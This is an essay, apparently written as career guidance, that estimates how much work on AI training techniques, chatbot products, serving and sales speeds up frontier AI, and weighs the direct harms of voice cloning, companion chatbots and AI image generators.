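Small teams with no product to sell have also changed how labs train models. Tri Dao, then a doctoral student at Stanford, and his colleagues published FlashAttention in May 2022. Attention compares tokens with one another, so a text of 10,000 tokens can need 100 million comparisons. Standard programs wrote the whole table of results to the chip's main memory and read it back, which often took longer than the arithmetic. FlashAttention processes the table in blocks small enough for the fast memory next to the processor, without ever storing the full table. The result is mathematically the same, so the method has no compute-equivalent gain, but training takes less time and the model can handle longer texts. Barnett's estimate of the hardware used corresponds to about eight A100 chips, which many university groups can afford.

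Labs would probably have got something like FlashAttention within a year or two anyway. In December 2021, less than six months before FlashAttention came out, Markus Rabe and Charles Staats at Google showed that attention can be computed without storing the full table in memory, although their version wasn't faster. Today it might take even less time. According to Kimi, an early version of Kimi K3 did most of the team's work on low-level chip code late in the model's development.

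Muon, an optimiser, came out of contests to train models quickly. The standard optimiser, AdamW, sets a separate step size for each weight, whereas Muon works on a whole matrix of weights at once. The update computed from training data for a matrix is often strong in a few directions and weak in the rest. Muon makes all the directions about equally strong, so that the model also learns from the weak ones.

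Keller Jordan and several collaborators developed the optimiser Muon for public contests to train a small network to a fixed score as fast as possible. One contest uses CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs. According to *Muon optimizer*, the software's download page, Muon cut the time to reach 94% accuracy from 3.3 seconds to 2.6 on a single chip. In another contest, to match the smallest version of GPT-2, it improved the speed record by a factor of 1.35. A blogger who writes as varunneal reports that continued competition, including refinements to Muon, has since cut the GPT-2 record from 45 minutes to about 2.2. The blogger also quotes Jordan on papers that claim good results for new optimisers: "I only trust speedruns." His view is reasonable because anyone can rerun a winning entry.

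Moonshot then tried Muon on much larger models. The first, Moonlight, had 16 billion parameters and trained on 5.7 trillion tokens, according to *MuonAll* (2025). To make Muon work at that size, Moonshot added a standard method for keeping weights small and adjusted the size of the updates. In a bigger test, some of the scores that attention uses to compare tokens rose above 1,000, which can ruin a training run. For Kimi K2, Moonshot therefore shrank the weights that produced a score whenever it passed 100. The trillion-parameter model finished training without a sudden jump in its error, less than a year after Muon's first contest records.

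Other developers then adopted Muon, including DeepSeek, which used it to train most of DeepSeek-V4's weights. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) reports that Muon matched or beat AdamW in tests on two Nvidia models, with 30 billion and 72 billion parameters. Muon kept improving as the batch size (the number of tokens processed between weight updates) grew, while AdamW did not. Larger batches let frontier labs spread a training run over more chips.

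If a 1.35-fold saving held at the frontier, it would equal about three and a half months of progress in pretraining methods, at the 2.8-fold yearly rate found by Ho and colleagues. The engineer's three years on a pretraining team add about 20 minutes of progress. This comparison overstates Muon's effect, because the saving was measured on a small model and Moonshot had to do a lot of work to scale the method up. *NorMuon* (2025) also describes two related optimisers that already existed, Shampoo (2018) and SOAP (2024), whose demands for memory and communication between chips had limited their use. Someone would probably have found a version that needed less of both before long. But even a small fraction of three and a half months is far more than most lab employees contribute, and nobody needed a job at a lab to work on Muon.

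### Tracing 36 techniques to their origins

Famous cases are a biased sample because people remember the ideas that spread. A fairer test starts with finished models and traces their techniques back to their sources. Barnett catalogued 36 innovations that developers used to pretrain Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two of the best open models of 2024. Companies produced 29 of them and universities produced seven.

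The papers' experiments show what each technique was originally for. By a rough count, seven of the 36 techniques came mainly from work on something other than training language models.

| Technique | Year | Original use |
|---|---|---|
| Warp specialisation (giving groups of threads on a chip different jobs) | 2014 | Simulating combustion |
| Byte-pair encoding (splitting rare words into fragments) | 2015 | Translation |
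| Transformer | 2017 | Translation |
| AdamW | 2017 | Image recognition |
| SentencePiece (a tool for splitting text into tokens) | 2018 | Translation |
| GPipe (spreading a network's layers over many chips) | 2018 | Image recognition and translation |
| RMSNorm (keeping a network's internal numbers in range) | 2019 | Mainly translation |

All seven techniques in the table date from 2019 or earlier. The catalogue has ten techniques from those years. None of its 26 newer techniques clearly belongs in the table. The closest is the use of 8-bit number formats, which a 2022 study tested on both image and language models. Rotary position embedding came from a chatbot company, but its inventors were working on language models. No technique in the catalogue came from voice cloning or image generation.

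The likely reason is that large language models were a small part of the field before 2020. Since then, thousands of researchers have worked on them directly, so labs depend less on ideas from other areas. Translation work produced the transformer, but it may no longer speed up frontier AI as it did then.

The catalogue misses some contributions from other fields. It traces each technique to the paper that introduced it but not to the earlier work that paper built on, so attention and residual connections don't appear separately. It also leaves out post-training. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) describes GRPO, DeepSeek's reinforcement-learning method, as a modification of the widely used PPO algorithm that uses much less memory. OpenAI introduced PPO in 2017 with tests on simulated robots and Atari games. Labs that publish nothing may rely on different sources.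 Barnett also warns that developers tend to cite their own work, and five of the 17 innovations he lists for DeepSeek-V3 are DeepSeek's own.

DeepSeek-V4, a newer model, shows a similar pattern. Its main additions are Muon, compressed attention and the parallel shortcuts. DeepSeek designed the compressed attention itself, and the shortcuts build on work at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. The model still uses a training method that makes it predict several future tokens at once, which Meta researchers had also developed. Of the three additions, only Muon came from a small independent group, and its inventors were competing to train language models.

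Labs also copy each other quickly. Kimi K2 uses DeepSeek's attention design, and DeepSeek-V4 uses Muon, the optimiser that Moonshot had scaled up. In July 2026, Kimi K3 applied Muon separately to each of the parallel parts of attention. By September, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) had the same refinement and cited supporting results from Kimi K3 and another Chinese model, GLM 5. In November, Kimi K3.1 Pro replaced 24 of its 93 attention layers with a version of DeepSeek's sparse attention (Raschka, *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*). An improvement at one open lab can therefore reach its rivals within months, while one at a voice start-up may never reach them. These are all open models, though, and the leading closed labs may be more secretive.

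The count shows where frontier techniques come from, but the engineer needs to know how often an outside project produces one. Suppose researchers in translation, vision and other fields published 20,000 papers between 2014 and 2019, and seven of them, or about one in 3,000, supplied techniques in the catalogue. The 1% relevance used earlier would be right if each success did 30 times as much for the frontier as the same effort at a lab. A factor of 30 is plausible for the transformer, but a relevance of 0.1% seems closer for a product team in 2026 that publishes nothing. With that relevance and the lower elasticity from the labour estimates, three years at the voice start-up would bring frontier AI forward by about one second through the start-up's techniques.

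### Which projects are likely to spread

Asking whether a method would still make sense without the audio or images is a better guide to its use in frontier models than the name of its field. AdamW was tested on photographs, but it can adjust the weights of any neural network, including a language model. A method that makes a cloned voice breathe in natural places has no use in a language model.

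General methods matter more if they help with very large training runs. One expert 80,000 Hours consulted thinks the biggest effect on timelines comes from making it more efficient to train large models with an understanding of the world. The same expert thinks applying machine learning to a real-world problem deserves much less scrutiny. Of the 36 innovations on Barnett's list, 16 make training more efficient or spread it over more chips, which supports this view. The engineer at a small company could still contribute to such work, since about half of the innovations needed no more than eight H100s. But the hardware used for a typical innovation has roughly doubled each year, and if that continues, the median one will need around 1,000 H100s in 2028.

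Publication makes copying much easier. Jordan's group released its code, so Moonshot could test it without hiring anyone. Another expert in 80,000 Hours' collection therefore advises people to choose companies that won't advance frontier capabilities or release their code, and to get a clear statement that the research will stay closed. Barnett's catalogue can't show how much keeping research closed would help, because outsiders can trace only published techniques. It would probably delay the spread of a good method more than prevent it, since employees who know the method eventually leave.

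Shazeer and Su both took their knowledge from chatbot companies to developers of much larger models, and Jordan went to OpenAI after his contest results. For an ordinary engineer, a move like this probably matters far more than any technique she invents. If three years at the voice start-up raise her chance of later spending three years on a frontier pretraining team by five percentage points, that adds about a minute of expected acceleration, roughly 50 times the one second from the start-up's techniques. She also has more control over this effect than over what happens to a published method, because it depends largely on which job she chooses next.

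## How serving models and building products pays for the next ones

The engineer wouldn't train models at the customer-service chatbot firm, and she probably wouldn't invent anything a lab wants to copy. But the firm pays a lab for every reply, and the labour formula leaves that money out. To compare the chatbot job with the other two offers, she has to convert those payments into minutes as well.

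### From a customer's bill to the next training run

A lab sells access to its current model and spends part of the income on developing the next one, which it hopes will attract more customers. Growing sales also lead investors to expect much larger sales later, so they give the lab money years in advance to order chips and data-centre space. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. This year's customers therefore mainly affect how much the company can train in 2027 and 2028.

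Investors are paying for faster research as well as a share of today's sales. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, identifies "closing the loop", which means using AI to develop better AI, as the core business plan in Anthropic's prospectus. The company tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this.

Anthropic had to publish its accounts before it sold shares to the public in November 2026, so most of its figures below are company statements. OpenAI has filed for a listing only confidentially. Ed Zitron reported its 2025 accounts, and the Financial Times verified them, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Outsiders have to rely mostly on press reports citing unnamed sources for OpenAI's 2026 revenue.

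| Item | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's revenue, January to June 2026 | $16.29 billion | Company filing |
| Anthropic's revenue, July to September 2026 | $16.96 billion | Company filing |
| Anthropic's compute bill, January to June 2026 | $8.95 billion | Company filing |
| Part of that bill for serving customers | $2.38 billion | Company filing |
| Part for training, research and internal use | at least $5.93 billion | Estimate by Tom's Hardware |
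| OpenAI's revenue, 2025 | $13.07 billion | Leaked accounts |
| OpenAI's total costs, 2025 | $34 billion | Leaked accounts |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft, its largest compute supplier, 2025 | close to $17 billion | Leaked accounts |

Anthropic spent about $5 billion more on compute in the third quarter, according to Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge*.

Each dollar of revenue now leaves Anthropic much more to spend on research than it did a year ago. In the first half of 2025, only 12 cents of each dollar remained after the cost of serving customers. A year later, 85 cents remained, or 66 cents after also subtracting marketing and resellers' fees. OpenAI spent about $2.60 for every dollar it earned in 2025, so investors funded most of its spending that year.

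### What a $10 million customer adds

Suppose the chatbot firm has 50 employees and pays Anthropic $10 million a year. That would make it one of the lab's larger customers, since only about 250 spend that much, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, scaled up to a year, is about $68 billion, so the firm would supply about 0.015% of it.

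Most of this money would probably have reached a frontier lab anyway. If the firm closed, many of its clients would buy a similar chatbot that runs on the same model or a rival's. If 80% of the payments would have reached frontier labs anyway, the firm brings them $2 million a year that they wouldn't otherwise have. Anthropic spent about 36% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 on compute for training, research and internal use. At that rate, the firm adds roughly $730,000 a year to research.

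The pay comparison used an illustrative $50 billion a year for research at all the frontier labs. Anthropic's research compute alone costs about $12 billion a year, so $50 billion is a reasonable order of magnitude. As before, duplicated work reduces the effect, and the middle estimate for labour implies a loss of about a quarter. The calculation for three years is then:

> 3 × $730,000 / $50 billion × 0.75 = 0.000033 years, or about 17 minutes

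That is the whole firm's effect. If the engineer accounts for a fiftieth of its business, and someone else would have done half of her work, she brings frontier AI forward by about 10 seconds.

Investment could increase this. At the offer price, Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion with all potential shares included, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). That is about 22 times its run rate, so $2 million of additional annual revenue might add $44 million to its market value. The company sold about 7% of itself in the offering and a private sale alongside it, and 7% of $44 million is about $3 million more from investors. If all of it went to research, the engineer's 10 seconds would become about 25. This is a generous estimate, because investors don't value a company by applying a fixed multiple to each customer's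 bill.

Even the higher figure is only about a fiftieth of the 20 minutes from the pretraining job, but it is more than the one second the voice start-up adds through its techniques. Most product firms that buy from a lab probably speed up frontier AI more through the money they pay it than through their ideas.

The customer's share is 0.015%, and an average frontier researcher is only about 0.01% of the workforce, so anyone who dismisses the customer as negligible because of the percentage, as people often do, should dismiss the researcher too. The chatbot job has a much smaller effect because 50 people share the customer's contribution and most of the money would have come in without them. An engineer would have a larger effect at a firm that sells to people who would never otherwise have used a frontier model. If 80% of the firm's payments were additional instead of 20%, the engineer's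 10 seconds would become about 40.

### Selling access and raising money

Suppose the engineer's friend works in sales at the lab and personally brings in contracts worth $10 million a year. Under the same assumptions, those contracts bring frontier AI forward by 17 minutes over three years, and she doesn't share the credit with 49 colleagues. If the lab could have replaced half of her work, her effect is about 9 minutes, nearly half that of an average pretraining researcher. At $25 million a year, her effect would be slightly larger than the researcher's.

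The salesperson's effect depends heavily on where her customers come from. If she persuades a bank to switch from OpenAI to Anthropic, the frontier labs as a group gain almost nothing. If she sells to a hospital chain that had no plans to use AI, nearly all the revenue is new. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also resell Claude through their cloud marketplaces, which brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, so a salesperson at Amazon may be doing the same job without working for a frontier lab.

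Fundraising involves larger sums. Anthropic itself sold 956.4 million shares, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO*, and its co-founders sold the rest. One more cent per share would have given the company another $9.6 million. If it spent all of that on research, frontier AI would arrive about 75 minutes sooner.

It is hard to credit any one employee with that cent, though. The Tech Portal reports that Anthropic had planned to sell fewer shares, at $70 to $78 each. It charged $83, which suggests that investors were eager to buy regardless of who prepared the slides. A fundraiser at a new lab with no revenue probably matters more, because the lab might close without the money. Even then, some of the money might otherwise have gone to another frontier lab.

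The private sale raised $26 billion from companies including Nvidia, Broadcom, Alphabet and Microsoft, all of which also sell chips or computing services to the lab. Critics call such arrangements circular, because the money returns to the investors when the lab pays for compute. This makes little difference to how fast AI advances, as long as the lab gets chips it couldn't have afforded otherwise.

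### Why faster serving makes training cheaper

An engineer who makes a chatbot answer faster can also speed up the training of new models, if her lab uses reinforcement learning. Each training step starts with the model writing many attempts at a task, perhaps 16 solutions to the same programming problem. The model generates these attempts in the same way it generates answers for users. This is slow because it has to write tokens one after another, while the later adjustment of the weights can process every token of a finished attempt at once. The developers of OpenRLHF, an open-source library for this kind of training, estimate that writing the attempts takes about 80% of the time. If so, doubling the speed of serving shortens each step by 40%, and the lab can run 1.67 times as many steps in the same time.

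vLLM shows how work on serving reaches training. Woosuk Kwon and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, released it in 2023 as free software for running language models. Earlier systems set aside one continuous stretch of memory for each reply's KV cache, long enough for the longest reply the user might get. In the Berkeley team's measurements, such systems used only about 20% to 38% of this memory for actual results. vLLM divides the cache into small blocks and assigns them as the reply grows, much as an operating system manages a computer's memory. More conversations then fit on each chip, and the team reported two to four times as much output at the same response time.

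vLLM was built to serve chatbots cheaply, but the same design suits reinforcement learning particularly well. When a model makes 16 attempts at one problem, vLLM can store the results for the problem's text once and share them across all the attempts. OpenRLHF and verl, a similar library from ByteDance, both use vLLM to generate attempts. DeepSeek also describes using it to train R1, the reasoning model it released in January 2025.

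vLLM's effect on the leading closed labs is less certain. They publish little about their own serving systems, so outsiders can't tell how much those draw on vLLM. Other open systems, such as SGLang, offer similar savings, and without vLLM somebody else would probably have managed the cache in blocks before long. A programmer who contributes to vLLM today may have more influence on developers of open models than on Anthropic or OpenAI.

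A serving engineer inside a lab has a more direct effect. If half of the lab's research compute goes to generating model outputs and she cuts the compute needed for each output by 1%, the lab can run about 0.5% more experiments on the same chips. By the earlier cost-share estimate, at a lab with 2,500 researchers, that contributes as much as 25 average colleagues. The chatbot firm's engineers can't do this because they buy replies by the token and never see the software that produces them.

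### Usage data and publicity

Developers also learn from their products what their models get wrong. Whether a programmer accepts or deletes a suggested line of code is a little evidence of its quality, and with enough users, developers can train a model on those choices. Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, reported in September 2025 that it had used them to retrain the model that suggests a programmer's next edit. That model was handling more than 400 million requests a day. The new version made 21% fewer suggestions, and the share that users accepted was 28% higher.

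This return is usually smaller for a firm that only buys access. OpenAI and Anthropic say they don't train on data that business customers send through their APIs unless the customer agrees. The chatbot firm's conversations should therefore stay out of the next model, although its staff may still report failures to the lab or help test a new release. The engineer can ask whether the firm has agreed to share its data. Even if it has, a million complaints about late parcels would probably do very little to improve a frontier model.

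Publicity can have a much larger effect, but very few products attract that much attention, and another customer-service bot in 2026 won't. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, developers could already buy access to closely related models. But ChatGPT's popularity alarmed Google's managers, who hurried to release a rival. OpenAI's competitors might have reacted much less to a research paper about the same model. Other labs were also developing chatbots, so a similar surprise would probably have come within a year or two anyway.

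### Cursor becomes Grok Build

Cursor began as application work, and for years it resold other companies' models inside its editor. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Ends Cursor Partnership Over SpaceX Buyout* reports that Claude powers a large share of Cursor's use. Neither company says what Cursor pays Anthropic, but Anews' *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic's accounts, no customer contributed more than 10% of its $33.2 billion in revenue over the first nine months of 2026. Cursor therefore paid at most about $3.3 billion in that time, and perhaps far less.

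If a firm like Cursor paid a lab $1 billion a year, the formula would give about 29 hours of acceleration over three years, 100 times the chatbot firm's 17 minutes. This again assumes that 20% of the money is additional, which may be too high for Cursor, because Anthropic sells its own coding agent and a programmer who lost access to Claude in one editor could quickly find it in another.

Cursor also trained its own coding model, Composer, using reinforcement learning on programming tasks, and released it in October 2025. Some of its engineers were therefore doing work much like post-training at a lab, even though most customers still thought of Cursor as a code editor.

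In April 2026 Cursor partnered with SpaceX, which had absorbed Elon Musk's AI lab, xAI, two months earlier. The agreement combined Cursor's product with SpaceX's computing resources and gave SpaceX the option to buy Cursor for $60 billion. The sale closed on 14 August. Any engineer who had joined Cursor to avoid working for a frontier lab now worked for a company that owned one.

Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* announced that the lab would stop supplying the editor and proposed a shutoff date of 12 November. OpenAI said it couldn't be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms. Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had broken those terms, and Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* explains that xAI had trained its own models on OpenAI's model outputs. So a product that resells a lab's model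 can also give a rival material for distillation.

OpenAI did not go through with the cutoff. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*, reports that OpenAI extended the deadline when it arrived and announced a new agreement on 2 December. SpaceX renamed the editor Grok Build that week, and the editor now offers OpenAI's whole GPT-6 family. The agreement includes stronger restrictions on how SpaceX can use the models and their outputs.

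The dispute gives some evidence about how much of a product firm's payments are additional. Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, said OpenAI's models served only about 5% of Cursor's traffic, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*. Under the original plan, programmers could have kept using those models in the editor by paying OpenAI directly. Much of the money would then have reached OpenAI anyway, which supports the assumption that most of it isn't additional.

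The purchase probably does more to speed up frontier AI than any bill Cursor paid. SpaceX gained a widely used product through which to sell its Grok models, along with engineers who already knew how to train coding models. Someone joining a successful application firm should therefore consider who might buy it, especially if the firm has started training its own models.

### When money isn't what a lab lacks

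The $10 million calculation assumes that more money lets a lab do more research. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion of it, so for now it doesn't seem short of cash. Chips are scarcer, and Anthropic says its available compute can't meet customer demand. If the chatbot firm left, other customers could take up the capacity, and the lab's revenue would hardly change.

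In the short run, another customer might slow research a little. Anthropic treats its chips as one shared pool, and earning $10 million of revenue takes about $1.5 million of compute. If the lab takes that compute from experiments, researchers have to wait longer, although the profit can pay for more chips later.

Over several years, money looks more like a real limit. At the end of September, Anthropic had committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. About $70 billion falls due within 12 months, slightly more than its current annual revenue. The company can keep ordering on this scale only if sales continue to grow or investors believe they will. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that misjudging growth by a year could bankrupt it. A lab that fears this will order fewer chips when sales disappoint, even if it has plenty of cash.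 The engineer's 10 seconds therefore better reflect her effect on models two or three years away than on the next release.

Product firms also compete with frontier labs for staff. If the chatbot firm hires one average researcher who would otherwise have spent three years on a pretraining team, it delays frontier AI by about 20 minutes. This slightly outweighs the firm's payments, which bring frontier AI forward by 17 minutes. A start-up that hires several such people could slow the frontier on balance, though that may change if a lab buys it.

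Most application engineers never had an offer from a frontier lab, so hiring them doesn't slow frontier AI. The engineer with three offers did have one, and if she chooses the chatbot firm over the pretraining team, she speeds up frontier AI by 10 to 25 seconds through her share of the firm's payments, instead of by 20 minutes.

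## Direct harms from voice cloning, companion chatbots and image generators

Three years of work at the voice start-up would bring frontier AI forward by only about one second through the firm's techniques, so the case against the job depends mainly on the harm that criminals could do with cloned voices. The case against many jobs at companies that make companion chatbots or image generators may also depend mainly on the direct harms of their products.

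### Cloned voices and fraud

The FBI received 22,364 internet crime complaints that mentioned AI in 2025, about 2% of all complaints, according to its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). Victims reported losing $893 million in these cases, about 4% of all reported losses.

Cloned voices probably account for a small part of these losses. Investment scams made up $632 million, and the criminals behind them use AI to write thousands of different conversations as well as to fake celebrities' voices. Most people associate voice cloning with distress scams, in which a caller pretends to be a relative in trouble. Victims reported losing just over $5 million to these scams, and the FBI doesn't say how many of the callers used a clone. Distress scams predate voice cloning and can work without it, because a frightened grandparent on a bad line can mistake a stranger for a grandson. Criminals also use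 cloned voices to pose as executives and request payments. Businesses lost $30 million to scams of this type that involved AI, but that figure includes emails written by chatbots.

The true losses could also be much higher. Victims can report a cloned voice only if they realise it was one, so the most convincing clones are the least likely to appear in the figures. The FBI thinks many victims of investment scams similarly don't know how much AI was involved. The report has no AI figures for earlier years, so it can't show whether cloning has made distress scams more common.

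*Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?*, a 2025 test by the American non-profit Consumer Reports, found that commercial products do little to stop people from cloning a voice without permission. Its investigators tried to clone an employee's voice from existing audio with six products. IT Brew (2025) reports that ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo only asked them to tick a box or make a similar declaration that they had the right to use the voice. Resemble AI asked for a live recording, but NBC Miami reports that the investigators got round this by playing the audio from a computer.

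Descript had the strongest check, which required the speaker to read out a consent statement. IT Brew says the check was easy to bypass, while NBC Miami says the statement was hard to fake without a clone from another service. Both can be true, because four of the other products would have supplied that clone to anyone who ticked a box. The test doesn't show how many fraudsters use commercial products, and some may run free software on their own computers. The companies may have improved their checks since the test.

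The same technology helps people who are losing their speech. Someone with motor neurone disease can record her voice while she still has it, then type sentences for a clone to say. In July 2024 Jennifer Wexton, a member of the US Congress with a degenerative brain disease, used a clone of her earlier voice to address the House of Representatives. In a study published the following month, surgeons at the University of California, Davis, placed electrodes in the brain of a man whose speech had become very hard to understand. Software decoded his intended words with about 97% accuracy and read them aloud in a voice modelled on old recordings of him. The cloning let him sound like himself, but he could have communicated the same words with a standard synthetic voice.

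A patient who has already lost her voice can't read out a consent statement, so a check like Descript's would exclude her unless the company accepted other proof of consent, such as confirmation from a speech therapist.

The engineer can roughly estimate her part in the fraud. Suppose that cloned voices cost Americans $50 million a year, ten times the reported losses from distress scams, and that criminals make a tenth of the clones with the start-up's product. If 80% of those criminals would otherwise have used a rival's tool, the start-up adds $1 million a year to the losses. If it has 20 employees and half of her work is replaceable, her share is $25,000 a year. If the start-up also gives 200 patients a year their voices back, many people would think the product worthwhile, though the benefits and losses fall on different people.

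### Companion chatbots and young users

A companion chatbot plays a friend, a partner or a fictional character. The best-known lawsuit over one concerns Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida who died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI and Google, which by then had hired Character.AI's founders. She alleges that he had formed an emotionally and sexually manipulative relationship with a Character.AI chatbot based on a *Game of Thrones* character. Character.AI argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred the case, but a federal judge let it proceed, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Google, Character.AI Move Toward Settling Teen Harm Lawsuits*.

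In January 2026 Google and Character.AI agreed to settle. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the Florida court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case. The companies also agreed to settle suits from families in Colorado, New York and Texas, according to Jamaica Gleaner (2026). They did not disclose the terms, and Fortune (2026) found no admission of liability in the filings.

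No court has decided whether the chatbot caused Setzer's death. JURIST notes that he had been struggling with his mental health. Lawsuits also can't show how common such harm is, because they start from the cases that ended worst. Among millions of young users, some would have died by suicide even if they had never opened the app. To find out whether companion chatbots increase suicides, researchers would have to compare young users with similar young people who don't use the chatbots.

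Experiments on adults have had mixed results. Julian De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard Business School found that a short conversation with an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as one with another person, and more than watching videos did. Cathy Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI ran a four-week trial in which they randomly assigned 981 adults to use ChatGPT by text or voice and to have different kinds of conversation. Participants who chose to use the chatbot more each day ended up lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable with other people.

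The longer trial doesn't show that heavy use causes loneliness, because participants chose how much to use the chatbot, and people who were becoming lonelier may have used it more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot. Both results could be right if a conversation relieves loneliness for an hour but a habit of such conversations replaces time with friends. Neither experiment included children, who are the main concern in the lawsuits.

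Regulators have acted without waiting for better studies. In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including Character.AI, Meta and OpenAI, to explain how they test their companion chatbots and limit the risks to children. In January 2026 Kentucky's attorney general sued Character.AI. China's rules on human-like AI services took effect in July 2026. A December 2025 draft would have required companies to remind users to take a break after two hours, get a guardian's consent before offering emotional companionship to a child, and have a person take over when a user talked about suicide. These duties create work for engineers. Character.AI had already taken a more drastic step in November 2025, when it ended open-ended chats for under-18s.

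### Image generators and abuse imagery

The evidence on image generators includes direct counts of illegal material. Analysts at the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity, find child sexual abuse imagery online and check whether it meets the legal definition. The table combines figures from IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026), The Star's *AI used to generate thousands more child abuse videos in 2025* (2026), The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026) and The Free Press Journal's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026). The 2024 figure for still images is back-calculated from the published growth rate.

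| AI-made abuse imagery the IWF confirmed | 2024 | 2025 | January to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Videos | 13 | 3,440 | no figure |
| Still images | about 7,000 | about 4,500 | 6,310 |
| Reports containing such imagery | 193 | 491 | no figure |

The rise in videos is far too large to be explained by how they were counted. It happened as video generators became widely available. In 2025, 65% of the videos fell into the most extreme category in UK law. The count of still images is harder to interpret. It seems to have fallen by about a third in 2025 and then passed that year's total in six months, though part of this may reflect where the analysts looked. The 491 reports of AI-made material are still less than 0.2% of the 312,030 reports that the IWF confirmed in 2025.

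These figures can't measure how much people make and keep on their own computers, or how many children are affected. IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* warns that some creators produce large sets of images of the same child. Report Remove, a separate service that lets British children ask for intimate pictures of themselves to be taken down, received 420 reports of suspected fakes in the first half of 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025. CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* (2026) notes that some of these may come from ordinary photo editing.

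Adults are victims too. Early in 2026 Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's social network X, briefly let users turn photographs of real people into sexualised pictures. Sweden's deputy prime minister, Ebba Busch, was one victim, according to UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*. From a sample of 20,000 Grok images, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok had made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The estimate can't be compared directly with the IWF's counts, because it includes people in swimwear and doesn't establish who had consented. Even so, this one feature in a popular general product probably reached more victims in a fortnight than most specialised "nudification" apps, which digitally undress people in photographs, reach in a year.

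The dispute led to an EU ban that began to apply on 2 December 2026. It covers AI systems that make child abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. Companies may not sell a system designed to make such content, or a general one without reasonable measures to prevent it (Law Society of Ireland, *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps*, 2026). Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover (The Brussels Times, *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback*, 2026).

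It is too early to judge the ban's effect, but enforcement started weakly. UA.News reports that nine of the ten most popular nudification sites in the EU were still accessible that day, and that Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not yet appointed regulators. Philipp Hacker, a law professor quoted in Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026), expects the ban to make large companies think harder about safeguards. That seems more likely than the ban closing anonymous websites hosted outside Europe.

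### Jobs that raise or lower the harm

Two engineers at the same firm can have opposite effects on these harms. At the voice start-up, an engineer could build a consent check that compares the uploaded voice with a live reading of a random sentence. If it worked perfectly, criminals would stop using the product for the $5 million of fraud in the earlier example, but 80% of them would move to a rival, so losses would fall by only $1 million. The check would prevent much more fraud if every large provider had one, so someone who helps write an industry standard or a legal requirement may do more good than someone who perfects one company's check.

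At a company that makes companion chatbots, staff who verify users' ages and detect talk of suicide can reduce the harm. Staff who train the chatbot to keep people talking may increase it, if heavy use causes dependence. Adverts for these training jobs are unlikely to mention dependence and may refer to "engagement" or "retention" instead.

EU rules require providers to filter requests, scan finished pictures and review complaints, according to UA.News' *EU bans non-consensual intimate deepfakes*, so image companies now need people for this work. Testing carries legal risk, because a tester who gets a model to produce child abuse imagery may commit a crime. IWF's *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’* describes a UK proposal to give developers and child-protection bodies a legal defence for such tests. An engineer who takes a testing job should check that her employer has that protection.

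Whether a company releases a model's weights can matter more than any filter. A company that runs an image generator on its own computers can block requests and fix gaps in its filters as it finds them. Once people have downloaded the weights, they can remove the filters and train the model further on whatever pictures they like, and the company can't recall the copies. Britain has made it an offence to adapt a model to create child abuse material or to distribute such a model, but police can enforce this only if they find the offender.

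That makes work done before a release especially valuable. In 2023 Stanford researchers found more than 1,000 confirmed abuse images in LAION-5B, a public collection of links to pictures that developers had used to train image generators. An engineer who removes such pictures from the training data makes the model worse at producing them even after it leaves the company's control, although determined users can still train it on others.

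### Weighing direct harm against acceleration

The harms from acceleration and from fraud can be roughly compared in dollars. The earlier illustration assumed that each extra year of preparation lowers the chance of everyone dying by one percentage point. On that assumption, bringing frontier AI forward by one second causes about 2.5 deaths in expectation. US regulators commonly value a prevented death at more than $10 million, so the voice start-up's one second would cost over $25 million. The engineer's share of the fraud over the same three years would be $75,000.

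But the larger figure depends on an assumption that nobody can test, and people who welcome faster AI would count the same second as a benefit. If she added the two figures, the total would depend almost entirely on that guess, and the evidence on fraud would not noticeably change it. The one second is also a rough average, and the chatbot job would move the date by 10 to 25 seconds. Differences this small are a poor basis for rejecting the voice job, so its direct harms and benefits should count for more.

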